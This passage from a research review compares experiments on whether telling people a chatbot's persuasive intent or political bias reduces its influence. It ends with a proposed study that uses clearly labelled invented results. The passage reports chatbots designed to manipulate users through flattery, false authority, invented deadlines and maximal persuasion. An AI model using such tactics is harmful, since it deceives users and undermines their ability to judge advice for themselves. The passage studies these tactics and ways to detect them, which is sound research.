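| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That it was AI | Before, with a banner during the chat | 12.6 and 13.1 points out of 100 | 104% |
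| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Bias against their party, with facts about Altman | Before | 1.20 and 0.86 points out of 4 | 72% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Bias against their party | Before | 1.20 and 0.93 points out of 4 | 77% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | That AI can be biased | Before | 1.20 and 1.17 points out of 4 | 98% |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | That the assistant was biased | Before or after writing | Almost half a point on a five-point scale; no reduction | About 100% |

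The safest comparisons are within a single experiment, where the researchers randomly assigned the disclosures and kept everything else the same. In both experiments that allow such a comparison, telling people which side the chatbot was on reduced its influence, while giving them general information about AI had almost no effect. People presumably already knew that chatbots are machines and can be wrong, but didn't know what this one was meant to persuade them of.

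Timing and specificity may explain why DISARM removed so much of the effect. Participants saw each warning next to the words it concerned, so they didn't have to remember a card from the start of the chat or work out which sentences to distrust. But Smith and colleagues did not test the tags, explanations and summary separately. Their chatbot also used flattery and false authority to pursue harmful aims, so people who learned the truth had better reasons to reject its advice than people who learned that a campaign was giving them facts. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one group talking to Smith's chatbot only a statement of intent before the chat and another group the flags during it.

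### Exposed manipulation or ordinary distrust

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed their chatbot to build a logical case from evidence and not to rely on emotional appeals. They used AI models to check its 12,681 factual claims and classified 95.7 per cent as accurate. A participant who changed her mind less after reading the statement of intent may therefore have been rejecting good evidence because she disliked being persuaded, so the halved effect doesn't show that the chatbot's influence depended on manipulation.

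Some of her caution would be justified even if every claim were true. If a neutral adviser gives her six arguments for a policy and none against, she can infer that the case against it is probably weak, but from a campaigner she learns only that there are six arguments for it. Once she knows the chatbot is campaigning, she should give less weight to the absence of opposing arguments, though how much less depends on what it left out.

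DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that distrust alone can reduce an effect. Their chatbot had the same instructions with everyone, yet it lost influence both among Republicans who read that it leaned left and among Democrats who read that it leaned right. The two warnings can't both have been correct about its overall slant. If failing the publicity test proved manipulation, telling people what economists think would be partly manipulative, and surprise parties and blinded drug trials would be manipulative too. But the warnings were about political bias rather than the intention to persuade. The chatbot was also not a clear case of open persuasion, since it was told to choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible.

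None of these experiments disclosed an honest persuader's intent. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning people to an honest or a manipulative chatbot and telling a random half of each group that the chatbot is trying to change their minds. In the invented results below, the two chatbots are equally persuasive among people who aren't told this.

| Chatbot | Change without disclosure | Change with disclosure | Share surviving |
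|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 12 points | 9 points | 75% |
| Manipulative | 12 points | 3 points | 25% |

The honest chatbot loses 3 points after disclosure, which estimates how much people discount any persuader whose intent they know. The manipulative chatbot loses 9, so about 6 of those points reflect something more than this general discount. If both had lost 9 points, the experiment would give no evidence that disclosure had exposed manipulation in particular. A third group that had a neutral conversation would provide a baseline to subtract from each change.

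The honest chatbot could not announce its aim at the start, because there would then be no undisclosed version to compare. It could present representative evidence and include the best opposing arguments, and it could discuss its aim only if asked, answering truthfully. The statement of intent could then be identical for both chatbots and true of both.

Researchers could give some participants a description of each chatbot's methods. Learning that a chatbot invents deadlines should make people trust it less, but learning that it presents both sides might make them trust it more. The share of the honest chatbot's persuasive effect that remains after disclosure could then exceed 100 per cent.

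An experiment with DISARM would also need to flag some of the honest chatbot's replies at random. If people rejected those replies as readily as manipulative ones, they would be deferring to the flags rather than recognising manipulation. Such flags would themselves be a powerful way to influence people, and a company could place them on a competitor's honest advice.
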